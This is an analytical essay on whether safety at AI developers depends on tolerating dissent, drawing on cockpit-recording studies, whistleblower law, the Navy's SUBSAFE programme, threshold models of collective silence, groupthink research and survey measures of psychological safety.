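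The argument that safety needs tolerance of dissent has two gaps. Something else might catch a hazard that nobody mentions, and people who hear a warning might not act on it. Aircraft cockpit recordings help show whether speaking up is enough, and the Navy's submarine safety programme is the best test of whether other safeguards can replace it. The first question, though, is how much difference silence could make in principle.

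### What silence is worth as evidence

Suppose ten people are working on the launch of an AI model with a hidden hazard. Each of them notices it with probability 0.3. Anyone who notices it reports it with probability s, which is their reporting propensity and should rise with tolerance of dissent. One person therefore notices and reports the hazard with probability 0.3s. If the ten act independently, the chance that all of them fail to do so is (1 − 0.3s)^10, which gives:

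chance that someone reports = 1 − (1 − 0.3s)^10

This comes to about 96% at a tolerant company where s = 0.9 and 26% at an intolerant one where s = 0.1. The staff are equally observant, and the chance that at least one of them notices is 97% at both companies.

Raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts the chance of a report from 26% to 80%, but raising it again to 0.9 adds only about 15 points. A company can therefore get most of the benefit of tolerance even if its staff keep half of their concerns to themselves, provided that several people are in a position to notice each hazard.

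Now take the view of a manager who has heard nothing. Suppose 20% of launches have a hazard like this one and nobody ever reports a hazard that does not exist. If q is the chance that a real hazard goes unreported, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of a hazard after silence = 0.2q ÷ (0.2q + 0.8)

Silence lowers the probability of a hazard from 20% to about 1% at the tolerant company, where q is about 0.04, but only to 16% at the intolerant company, where q is about 0.74. Managers at the intolerant company hear nothing before 95% of launches, compared with 81% at the tolerant company, and could easily conclude that their operation is safer.

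These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the ten people act independently. Colleagues who use the same tools and read the same test report will tend to notice the same things, and in the extreme case either all ten notice the hazard or none do. Their willingness to speak may also rise and fall together, because they watch how the same manager treats people. At the extreme, either everyone who notices the hazard speaks or nobody does. The table gives results for both extremes.

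| | Someone reports, s = 0.9 | Someone reports, s = 0.1 | Hazard after silence, s = 0.9 | Hazard after silence, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten act independently | 96% | 26% | 1% | 16% |
| All ten notice or none does | 30% | 20% | 15% | 17% |
| All who notice speak or none does | 87% | 10% | 3% | 18% |

Shared blind spots nearly eliminate the advantage of tolerance, because ten people who see the same things are no better at noticing a hazard than one person. If a lab hires only people who agree with its founder, silence gives little reassurance, however kindly its managers treat critics. Shared fear, which one manager's outburst in a meeting could be enough to cause, does less damage to the tolerant company, but it still makes it about three times as likely that a hazard exists when nobody there speaks up.

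### Speaking up in the cockpit

Most research on speaking up about safety relies on surveys, imagined scenarios and simulators. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) studied what crews said before real accidents. They collected 172 transcripts, mostly from cockpit voice recorders, of accidents between 1962 and 2018 involving airlines from 42 countries. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation and marked those in which a captain, first officer or flight engineer raised a hazard or concern. They then scored the response over the next three turns: −1 if a colleague disagreed or reacted badly, 0 if nobody responded, 1 if someone agreed and 2 if someone acted at once.

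In all but two of the accidents, a crew member had raised a concern. Noort and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research in which people raised only about 44% of their safety concerns. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a crew counts as having spoken up if any member did so once, even if they kept other concerns to themselves. Even so, the result casts doubt on the view that accidents typically happen because nobody dared to speak up.

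In the transcripts, warnings fail for several reasons. Before Kalitta 808 stalled, the flight engineer warned twice about its airspeed, but the rest of the crew were looking for a strobe light near the runway and seem to have been too absorbed to take in the warnings. On Surinam 764, the first officer told the captain that he looked too high for the runway, and the captain replied that it was okay. The crew of SAS 751 agreed that their engines were failing, but the engines had taken in ice, and better communication could not have fixed them. Of these three cases, only the Surinam captain's reply looks like a rejection of dissent.

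Where crews listened poorly, concerns made up a smaller share of the conversation, and junior members in particular spoke up less. This fits the idea that being ignored once discourages people from trying again, although listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation between accidents. Noort and colleagues concluded that crews often ignored or rejected concerns, but the average response score was 0.89, close to verbal agreement. Crew members responded poorly more than once in 33 of the accidents and well every time in 82, so many crews crashed even though members raised concerns and others listened.

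The study also compared countries by power distance, the degree to which people accept inequalities of power as legitimate or unavoidable. Junior crew members were about 1.5 times less likely to speak up with a 50-point rise on a national index, half of its scale. But captains in high power distance countries did not listen any worse. Junior crew members may have been reacting to how they expected a captain to behave. If so, a manager who welcomes objections will still miss some until staff learn that they are welcome.

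In the early 1980s, airlines began to teach crew resource management, which is training in teamwork and communication. Listening improved afterwards, but crews in later accidents raised concerns less often than crews in earlier ones. Noort and colleagues suggested that a first officer does not need to repeat a warning the captain has already taken seriously. If they are right, counting objections is a bad way to measure tolerance, because good listening can reduce the count.

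All of these flights ended in an accident. When a first officer's warning led the captain to climb in time, the flight landed safely and its recording never entered the sample. Speaking up would therefore be nearly universal in the transcripts whether it prevents most accidents or hardly any. Noort and colleagues acknowledged this limit and explained that airlines closely guard recordings of normal flights and close calls. Pandolfo's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Safety listening*, came nearer to an answer by comparing how serious 412 incidents became. Listening helped teams recover an accurate picture of their situation after losing it, which in turn reduced the severity of the incident.

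Cockpits are also unusually good places to speak up, because the person who can act is sitting a few feet away and shares the danger. An engineer with doubts about an AI model may have to go through three managers to reach someone who can act.

### Whether speaking up prevents harm in ordinary workplaces

Researchers know much more about why people speak up than about what happens afterwards. A systematic review by Noort and others found 48 articles on speaking up about safety, which together covered 256 possible influences on it and 23 outcomes. Silla and Gracia (2025) knew of only two studies that had looked at different forms of voice and safety, and wrote that nobody had explored how speaking up to managers relates to safety performance.

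The largest synthesis is *See something, say something*, a meta-analysis by Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues that pooled 49 studies with 50,856 participants. Employees spoke up about safety more often where their leaders and colleagues supported it. Those who spoke up more also complied more with safety rules, even after controlling for safety knowledge and motivation. But complying with rules is not the same as avoiding injuries, and conscientious people may be more likely both to speak up and to comply. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that speaking up goes along with other safe behaviour, but only weak evidence that it prevents accidents.

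Changes in American employment law provide a better test of cause and effect. By default, an employer in the United States can dismiss a worker for any reason. From the 1970s, state courts recognised an exception that protected workers who claimed compensation for an injury, and in the 1980s it came to cover whistleblowers too. One state had the exception in 1970, 15 had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Because states adopted it at different times, Johnson and colleagues could compare the change in injury rates in states that had just adopted it with the change elsewhere. Adoption reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%, starting the following year.

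State statutes with the same purpose had a smaller and less consistent effect, and worked better where employers faced larger penalties. A company policy that forbids retaliation but doesn't penalise managers who ignore it probably resembles the weaker statutes.

The exception protected workers who reported danger, but it also protected workers who claimed money, which made injuries more expensive for employers. Johnson and colleagues found a larger effect at unionised employers, where workers get help with their claims, so at least part of the improvement probably came from this added cost rather than from workers' objections. Bozos and colleagues, in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, avoided this problem by studying state laws against lawsuits intended to silence critics. Injuries fell at workplaces in states with such a law, relative to the same firms' workplaces in other states, and they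 fell further where the law was stronger. But these laws protect people outside a company as well as its staff, so they do not isolate the effect of employees speaking up either.

Both studies concern injuries at work, where the person who notices a hazard is often the person at risk. They deal mainly with whether workers can object without being punished, so they cannot show whether people would be safer if managers also listened to objections and gave reasoned answers.

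### Rules and audits as a substitute

The US Navy has one of the best safety records of any organisation that works with a deadly hazard, though it is not known for letting junior people argue. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board, and within two months the Navy had created its Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, and a later page from NAVSEA, which runs the programme, repeats the claim. (USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified.) At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the forty years after Thresher sank. The change is too large to be luck, though SUBSAFE may not deserve all the credit,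 because submarines also improved in other ways.

SUBSAFE exists only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure it can resurface if water gets in. Within those limits it is very strict. Workers sign a record of each relevant job and test, and the Navy will not certify a submarine without those records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Auditors inspect individual submarines and the organisations that build and maintain them. Three separate offices then take part in the decision to certify. One owns the technical requirements, one manages the construction or repair programme, and one is responsible for safety and quality. Any of them can stop the process over an unresolved problem.

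The Thresher investigation suggests why this could work better than relying on brave individuals. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel. They found 14% below standard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The danger was documented before Thresher sailed, so a rule that no submarine sails without good evidence that its joints are sound would have kept it in port even if everyone involved had been too timid to object.

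However, SUBSAFE also has a procedure for dissent. Sullivan said that the official who approves a certification must first confirm that everyone concurs, and must discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions. The Navy's separate programme for nuclear reactors goes further. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, its leaders tell managers that when nobody offers a minority opinion, the managers become responsible for a thorough and critical examination. In the model's terms, they refuse to treat silence as good news. The Navy has made some dissent part of people's jobs, and made those people hard to overrule. NASA's safety offices had similar duties before the loss of Columbia, but they depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

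People also have to notice when rules have stopped working. The Navy changed its submarine safety criteria 37 times in their first 11 years. In the mid-1980s, an independent safety office and a group of senior experts found complacency after years of success, and people who had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Tacoma foundry case shows another weakness, whether or not SUBSAFE covered those castings. Any system that certifies submarines from signed records will accept a false one until somebody questions it.

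Outside verification is a related substitute for tolerance of dissent. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre funded by the US government, independently checks whether rockets are ready before US Air Force launches, free of cost and schedule pressure. The Columbia board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. The two groups differed in their rockets, budgets and customers, so the check may explain only part of the gap.

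Suppose the intolerant company in the ten-person model, with s = 0.1, hires an auditor whose chance of catching a hazard does not depend on what the staff say. To match the tolerant company's 96%, the auditor would have to catch about 94% of hazards alone. In practice, even an auditor embedded in the company learns much by talking to staff, so a company that frightens its employees will also make its auditor less effective.

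### What tolerance costs

The model so far has no false alarms. Suppose instead that each of the ten people has a 5% chance of mistaking a safe launch for a hazardous one. Over 100 launches, 20 of them hazardous, the tolerant company would get warnings about 19 of the hazardous launches and 30 of the 80 safe ones. The intolerant company would get warnings about 5 hazardous launches and 4 safe ones.

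A warning at the intolerant company is more likely to be right, at 57% compared with 39%, but the company would miss 15 hazards while the tolerant company would miss one. The tolerant company would hear of 14 more real hazards and get about 26 more false alarms. Accepting those false alarms is an easy choice if checking each alarm takes a day and a missed hazard could kill people, but a much harder one if each check holds up a product for three months.

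The tolerant company could save effort by investigating only when at least two people object. That would cut its false alarms from 30 to about 6, while its real warnings would fall only from 19 to 16. But it would miss every hazard that only one person had noticed. A lab employee with a handful of altered test cards, for example, would have to find a colleague who had noticed them too.

Organisations must also finish arguing at some point. Some companies ask employees to "disagree and commit", which means arguing as hard as they like before a decision and then helping to carry it out. This is compatible with tolerance of dissent if employees could argue their case to somebody able to change the decision, and if new evidence can reopen it. Without those conditions, asking people to disagree and commit amounts to asking them to be quiet. A surgical team cannot debate the choice of operation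 after the first incision, but a nurse who sees the patient's blood pressure collapse should still say so.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A company that finds a dangerous capability in an AI model may be right to tell only a few employees, since wider discussion could help somebody misuse it. If only three people in the calculation know enough to notice the hazard, the chance that someone reports it drops from 96% to 61% at the tolerant company, and to 9% at the intolerant one. Secrecy therefore makes it more important to listen to each person who does know. The Navy keeps many secrets about its submarines and still expects its certifying officials to resolve dissenting opinions.

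A different worry is that people can feel too safe. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*, studied routine job performance in nursing and four other settings. Performance improved with psychological safety up to a point, but very high levels could harm it. The harm was smaller in teams whose members held one another to account. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli gave the example of hospitals, which want nurses to follow the standard protocol every time they give medicine rather than try something different.

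Psych Safety, a website that promotes the concept, disputes the finding. It objects that the downturns are very small, rest on sparse data and conflict with some of the paper's own statistical models, and that nursing is not routine work. The site has an obvious interest in the matter, but small effects based on the few teams with very high scores do deserve caution.

Even if Eldor and her co-authors are right, their result applies more to departing from a procedure than to objecting to it. A nurse can give the standard dose every time and also tell the pharmacist that the standard dose is wrong. The danger comes when managers encourage staff to speak freely and staff take this as permission to improvise. The moderating effect of accountability in *The limits of psychological safety* suggests that a hospital can have both frank nurses and strict protocols. The Navy tries to achieve much the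 same combination with its welders.

### Three meanings of "needs"

Whether safety needs tolerance of dissent depends on what "needs" means. It could mean that safety is logically impossible without tolerance, that tolerance helps produce safety, or that tolerance serves a purpose that something else could also serve, but with drawbacks.

Tolerance of dissent is not logically necessary for avoiding accidents. An organisation that punishes every critic can still avoid them for decades through luck, or because its hazards are so few and familiar that its rules cover them all. Reason's account of safety culture includes people's trust that they can report safely, so on that account some tolerance is necessary by definition. We would still need evidence to know whether organisations with that kind of culture have fewer accidents than those without it.

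There is reasonable evidence that tolerating dissent improves safety. The argument from scattered knowledge explains how it would help, and the studies of American law suggest that protecting people from retaliation reduces injuries, even if some of the reduction has other causes. The evidence for listening is correlational, much of it from emergencies, and nobody has separately measured the effect of giving a reasoned answer. The benefit probably varies a great deal between organisations. It should be largest where people see different things and few of them see any one hazard, and smallest where everyone shares the same assumptions.

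SUBSAFE is the best reason to think that other arrangements can replace much of the tolerance of dissent that an organisation would otherwise need. Those arrangements include a permanent staff of auditors, offices that can halt work worth billions of dollars, and a willingness to keep a submarine in port because paperwork is missing. The Navy still needs some tolerance of dissent, because it relies on experts who can disagree with a programme manager and win.

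The substitute works because flooding is a known hazard. The Navy could write down what a sound pipe joint looks like and check every joint against the description. AI developers can do the same for a danger they already understand, such as the theft of a model's weights. They cannot write checks in advance for a capability that nobody expected a model to have, so they depend much more on whoever notices it first.

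## Whether a fragile ethos leads to suppression

An employee who notices an unexpected danger in an AI model may have to report it to managers who have already told customers when the model will launch. Managers who are firmly committed to safety will want to know, even though they will dislike the news, but those whose commitment is about to give way may prefer that nobody mentions it.

According to the fragile-ethos hypothesis, the more easily a developer's commitment to safety gives way under pressure, the more its leaders gain by silencing people who point this out, and the more likely they are to do so. But leaders who would gain from silence might still not punish anyone, because they are decent, have not noticed how fragile their commitment is, or fear that punished employees would go to the press.

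Counting punished critics would be a poor test of whether a fragile ethos leads to suppression. Suppose two labs, one with a robust ethos and one with a fragile ethos, each launch ten models under commercial pressure. The robust lab cuts testing short once, and the fragile lab does so seven times. Each cut draws two objections, and managers at both labs punish one objector in four. On average, the robust lab punishes 0.5 people and the fragile lab punishes 3.5, although critics face the same risk at both. The hypothesis predicts a higher risk per objection at the fragile lab, so testing it requires a record of objections as well as punishments.

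### What leaders gain from silence

At a robust lab, an engineer who says "we are cutting corners" is usually mistaken, and a manager can settle the matter by showing her the test records. At a fragile lab she is often right, and her silence spares the leaders from admitting that more testing would have cost too much.

Managers also have more to lose from an objection once they have made the compromise it challenges. If an engineer asks for ten more days of testing before a lab announces its launch date, agreeing only takes ten days. After the announcement, agreeing also means disappointing customers and admitting that somebody approved a test that was too short. Ignoring her is risky too, because her message is evidence that managers knew of the problem, and a court might read it if the model later causes harm. The same manager could therefore welcome criticism before the announcement and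 resent it afterwards.

Research on managers makes such resentment plausible. In *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of their work on why staff keep quiet, Morrison and Milliken observe that people often ignore negative feedback, dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of its source. Managers find it less legitimate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates than from their own bosses. Nathanael Fast and colleagues surveyed 41 managers and 148 of their staff at a multinational oil company. Managers who doubted their own abilities were the least likely to listen to staff and act on what they said, as Fradera (2014) reports in an article for the British Psychological Society. But managers can lack confidence in their competence without lacking commitment to safety, or the reverse. The oil company study therefore shows only part of the hypothesis, that people who feel threatened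 listen less.

Leaders may also want to protect a reputation for safety, which helps a developer recruit researchers who worry about AI and reassure customers and regulators. A critic can damage that reputation only by revealing something outsiders did not know. A lab that does all the testing it promises, even if it promises only four days, therefore has little to fear from a frank employee. A lab that promises fourteen days and carries out four has the most to lose. Silencing its critics is risky, though, because news that a lab has punished someone for raising a concern can do more harm than the concern itself. Leaders who understand this will prefer quiet methods, such as no longer inviting the critic to meetings.

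Finally, an objection can show other employees that they are not alone. If 60 people in a lab privately think the testing is too short, the lab can still carry on without conflict as long as each of them believes the other 59 are satisfied. One person who objects in front of colleagues may change that, even if her argument is weak.

### How one dismissal can silence a hundred people

The economist Timur Kuran developed this idea to explain revolutions. He used the term "preference falsification" for people misrepresenting what they want because of social pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and then lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applied the argument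 to the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. By hiding their feelings, people had misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of a successful uprising, and had given governments they privately despised "an aura of invincibility".

The twelve people at the imaginary Lab B who began to answer 4 in their safety survey were falsifying their preferences in the same way. When one such person speaks honestly, the effect depends on how the others react. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had modelled this a decade before Kuran.

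Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considered decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them. His main example was joining a riot, but the model works equally well for objecting to a launch. A person's threshold is the number of colleagues who must speak before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 speaks first, and someone with a threshold of 40 waits for 40 others. If r(t) is the share of staff who have spoken by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

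r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when a round adds no new speakers. Suppose 100 employees all have doubts about a launch, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 have spoken. Small changes to the group can produce very different results.

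| The 100 employees | How many speak |
|---|---|
| One person at each threshold from 0 to 99 | 100 |
| The same group, but one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| The original group, but something deters the person with a threshold of 0 | 0 |
| Two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, but something deters one of the two at 0 | 99 |

When one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the average threshold goes from 49.50 to 49.51, a change that no survey of willingness to speak would detect. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe one of his two almost identical crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. A company's board could easily make the same mistake, seeing a staff revolt in the first case and one disgruntled employee in the second.

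In the model, it does not matter why the first speaker is missing. Suppose a lab dismisses her because she copied confidential files, and everybody involved acts in good faith. The other 99 people stay quiet, as they would if the lab had dismissed her for her opinions. Leaders with a fragile commitment can therefore silence many people by dismissing one, but leaders with a robust commitment can also do this by accident.

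Hiring another outspoken engineer might not undo the damage. If the remaining staff still had thresholds from 1 to 99, a new colleague with a threshold of 0 would set off the same sequence again. But if the dismissal has made each of them wait for one more person to speak first, their thresholds now run from 2 to 100 and the new engineer speaks alone. This is a chilling effect, in which people become less willing to speak after they see someone apparently punished for speaking. It depends on what the onlookers believe, so a lab that dismisses a critic for an unrelated reason has to convince the rest of the staff that the criticism wasn't the cause, which is hard for a manager whom the critic had just embarrassed.

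The last row of the table is more encouraging. A lab with several people willing to dissent first, and several more who will dissent once a few others have, can lose any one of them and still hear from the rest.

Granovetter's evenly spaced thresholds are an illustration, and he did not test the model on real groups. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, called the even spread empirically implausible and also questioned the assumption that each person knows exactly when their threshold has been met. They simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds clustered around 25. When people judged their thresholds exactly, only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. When people had a small chance of acting too early or too late, with an average error of 3%, participation spread to everyone within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually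 acted early and restarted a stalled process.

This suggests that one dismissal would not hide a widely shared worry forever in a company of thousands. But in groups of ten, Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made the outcome only slightly more predictable. The people who know about a particular dangerous capability may be ten or fewer, so the most sensitive concerns could be the easiest to stifle. The simulation also assumes that people who speak up by accident can fall silent again without penalty, whereas a real employee might lose her job.

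People react only to objections they hear about. Macy and Evtushenko noted that participation can stall because the next person who would join does not see enough of those who already have. A manager could leave every critic feeling alone, without punishing anybody, by meeting each one privately, listening politely and asking for discretion.

Objecting is also less dangerous in a company than in a dictatorship, so silence should be easier to break. Martin and Rifkin, who study resistance within bureaucracies, point out that most bureaucracies have no overt control over physical violence. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests Kuran's theory in computer simulations, treats political cascades as possible but rare. And a cascade does not show that the objectors are right. If the hundredth person speaks because 99 others have, her objection may reflect their influence more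 than a problem with the launch. Leaders can reasonably worry about that, but hearing the early objections and answering them in public would usually be better than preventing them.

### Silence without an order

Leaders can suppress dissent without dismissing anyone. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) defines its title term as the widespread withholding of information about potential problems, and models how it develops. In this model, silence begins with managers who fear negative feedback and who believe, usually without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. These managers have little reason to consult their staff. If someone worries about a proposed change, they assume that the person feels threatened or has not understood it.

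Employees then discuss what they have seen. If a colleague criticises a policy and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion, some will conclude that she was passed over for speaking up, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. Staff who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm what the managers believed about them. In this account, staff fall silent without anyone ordering them to. The account is mainly a theory built from earlier research, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a small set of interviews.

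*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. About half (51%) said they generally felt comfortable speaking up, 23% said they did not, and 27% could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. Most people in this last group could discuss a task or project but not a broader concern about the organisation. Their position resembles that of staff at the imaginary lab, which welcomed corrections to its tests but excluded an engineer who questioned its strategy.

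Twelve of the 40 said they had kept quiet for fear of being seen as a troublemaker, a complainer or similar. Eleven feared damaging relationships, ten thought that speaking would change nothing, and nine feared retaliation, such as losing their job or a promotion. Eight did not want to harm or embarrass somebody else. People could give several reasons, and a difference of one or two people means little in so small a sample. Still, fewer than a quarter mentioned the kind of punishment that a policy against retaliation forbids.

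Twenty-six of the 34 who had kept quiet thought their colleagues were uncomfortable about raising the same issue. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," said a woman at an internet consulting firm. This complicates the idea that people stay silent because they do not realise how many others share their doubts. In Granovetter's model, a person waits for others to speak, so knowing that they agree in private is not enough. An anonymous survey that reveals widespread doubt might therefore not lead more people to speak up.

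The volunteers knew the study was about speaking to superiors, and the interviewers asked for stories about times they couldn't, so the 85% figure doesn't show how common silence is among workers in general. The interviews are more useful for understanding the reasons people gave for staying silent and how they had learned to do so, often by watching what happened to somebody else.

Some of that learning may happen long before a person joins the company. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They identified five:

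- The boss will take criticism of a practice personally, because the boss helped to create it.
- One should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

The research began with interviews at a large corporation. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson put the number at more than 230 and wrote that people held back good ideas as well as bad news. Later studies turned the five beliefs into survey questions, and the answers helped predict silence even after accounting for established measures. People often stayed silent without being afraid in the ordinary sense. Detert and Edmondson wrote, in a passage that appears in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out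 of place".

The belief that people need solid data before they raise a concern matters most for AI. An engineer who suspects that a model has an ability nobody has seen before will seldom have solid data, let alone a solution. The Thiokol engineers were in a similar position, but NASA's managers asked for the data. An engineer who holds this belief applies that standard to herself and stays silent, so no manager finds out about her concern.

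Detert and Edmondson thought that people learn these beliefs from parents, teachers and coaches. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues asked whether workplaces shape them too. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations, and found that members of the same team or organisation tended to share the beliefs. The beliefs accounted for part of the link between having a less open team manager and people's reasons for staying silent. Because the survey did not follow people over time, it does not show whether managers taught these beliefs to their teams. Three studies described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, including a laboratory experiment, found that a sense of powerlessness also contributes to silence.

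If silence is this common, finding it at an AI developer is weak evidence that the leaders suppressed dissent. The prevalence of silence also suggests a milder version of the fragile-ethos hypothesis. To overcome ordinary silence, managers have to ask for criticism repeatedly, answer it and visibly reward some of the people who offer it. Leaders who expect to break their commitments have less reason to do this. They can let staff stay silent and truthfully say that they have never punished anyone for speaking up. This version is more plausible than one in which leaders deliberately suppress dissent, but it is much harder to prove.

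### When conviction silences critics

The main rival hypothesis is that strong commitments suppress dissent. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis examined American foreign policy disasters, including the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to value unanimity more than assessing the alternatives realistically. The symptoms he listed include an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality, self-censorship, pressure on members who disagree, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep disturbing information from the leader.

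This could happen at a developer with a strong safety ethos. Suppose its staff believe that advanced AI is coming anyway and that the world is safer if careful people build it first. A colleague who wants to delay a launch may then seem to be helping careless competitors. Her friends may pressure her before any manager hears about it, and may do so because they care about safety. Morrison and Milliken's work offers some support, since they expected a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous to form more readily among similar people who work closely together and stay a long time.

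Janis's account has the same problem of hindsight as the case studies of institutional failures, because most of his cases had ended badly. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had people rate historical accounts of the decisions Janis had discussed, using a standard set of statements about group behaviour. Faults in the group's structure and procedures, such as a leader who was not impartial, predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion did not. In 1998 Roderick Kramer used records released since Janis wrote to argue that the preoccupation of Presidents Kennedy and Johnson with their political standing at home explained the decisions on Cuba and Vietnam better than a desire for harmony among their advisers.

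These criticisms weaken the claim that a strong shared commitment is enough to suppress dissent. If Tetlock's team was right, being close-knit poses little risk to a lab with fair procedures. Kramer's explanation is nearer to the fragile-ethos hypothesis, because it involves leaders protecting their reputations. But none of this work rules out suppression through loyalty. One interviewee in Milliken and colleagues' study, a chemist at a biotechnology firm, said that managers there valued loyalty above all else and held critical remarks against the people who made them.

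A single lab could fit both hypotheses, because a strong ethos can also be fragile. Its staff might dismiss a critic's concerns out of loyalty, while its leaders dismiss them to protect a launch date.

### When critics are harmless, or gone

A weak ethos, by contrast, may go with plenty of tolerance of dissent. If a developer has never claimed to put safety first, an employee who says that it does not is stating the obvious. Its leaders can listen, agree that the risk exists and launch anyway, because they have no broken promise to hide and know that the objection will not change the decision.

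So as commitment weakens, suppression might rise and then fall. It could be low where leaders mean what they promise, highest where they promise a lot but give way easily, and low again where they promise little. A study that compared only the most careful labs with the most careless ones might find no difference in suppression and wrongly reject the fragile-ethos hypothesis.

Employees can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two responses to an organisation in decline: leaving (exit) and complaining in the hope of improvement (voice). The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because customers who might have fought for improvement could send their goods by road.

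Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 employees regularly object to its decisions, and 15 of them resign over two years because competitors offer them interesting work. If those who stay behave as before, objections fall by three-quarters even though nobody has punished a critic. The lab's survey results will probably improve too. Skilled AI researchers can usually find another job quickly, so this could happen faster at an AI developer than at a shipyard.

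In Hirschman's theory, loyalty makes people reluctant to leave and therefore more inclined to stay and argue, which is almost the opposite of its effect in Janis's theory. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether colleagues see arguing as a service to the organisation or a betrayal of it. Departures do not always quieten those who remain. In a 1993 article on the fall of East Germany, Hirschman concluded that the flight of so many citizens in 1989 had encouraged others to protest. A resignation might likewise count as a voice in Granovetter's model if colleagues hear about it and the reasons for it.

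Exit and suppression are sometimes hard to tell apart. An engineer who resigns for a higher salary and one who resigns after six months without an invitation to a planning meeting may have identical personnel records. A man at an accounting firm told Milliken and colleagues that his employer treated people who left as traitors instead of asking why they had gone. A company that does this gives up its best chance of learning whether suppression led them to leave.

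### Telling the hypotheses apart

The hypotheses make different predictions about when critics suffer, what they have criticised and what happens once commercial pressure eases.

| Hypothesis | When critics fare worst | Which objections fare worst | After the pressure eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fragile ethos leads to suppression | Soon after leaders compromise on safety | Those that expose the compromise | Leaders treat new critics better |
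| A strong ethos suppresses dissent through loyalty | At any time | Those that question the mission or the leaders' good faith | Little changes |
| A weak ethos tolerates dissent | Critics go unpunished throughout | None, but costly ones never succeed | Little changes |
| Critics leave of their own accord | Critics go unpunished, but more resign after a compromise | None in particular | Objections stay rare until the lab hires new critics |

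A good test would start from pressure the lab did not choose, such as a competitor's surprise launch. Researchers would need a dated list of objections from before and after it, the answers people received, and the objectors' later pay, assignments and departures. They could then compare the objectors with similar colleagues who had said nothing. They should also look at how managers responded in the same weeks to complaints about unrelated matters such as office space. If managers became equally short-tempered about those, the cause was probably stress rather than a wish to hide a compromise on safety.

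Even a clear link between fragility and suppression would not show that fragility causes suppression. Market conditions could contribute to both. Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be more common in highly competitive markets where resources are shrinking, and the same conditions put pressure on safety. Suppression could also cause fragility, since a commitment may become fragile because nobody is left to defend it.

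No published study appears to have tested any of these hypotheses inside an AI company. The list of objections would be the hardest part to obtain, because a lab that suppresses criticism effectively will have few to list, and those will mostly be mild ones that managers answered politely. Researchers would therefore also need to ask staff about the objections they decided not to make, and those staff would have good reasons to be careful about answering.

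## What surveys and interviews can show

An anonymous questionnaire is the easiest way to learn about objections that people chose not to raise. Everyone in a company can fill it in within a week, without having to name a manager they fear. Researchers have used such questionnaires for decades in factories, hospitals and nuclear plants. The standard ones measure some parts of tolerance of dissent much better than others.

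### Two standard questionnaires

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, introduced a widely used measure of psychological safety. Members of a team rate seven statements on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". In paraphrase, the statements are:

- Teammates often hold a mistake against the person who made it.
- Members can bring up problems and tough issues.
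- People on the team sometimes reject others for being different.
- It is safe to take a risk on this team.
- It is hard to ask teammates for help.
- No teammate would deliberately undermine my efforts.
- The team values and uses my skills.

Agreeing with the statements about mistakes, rejection and asking for help lowers the score.

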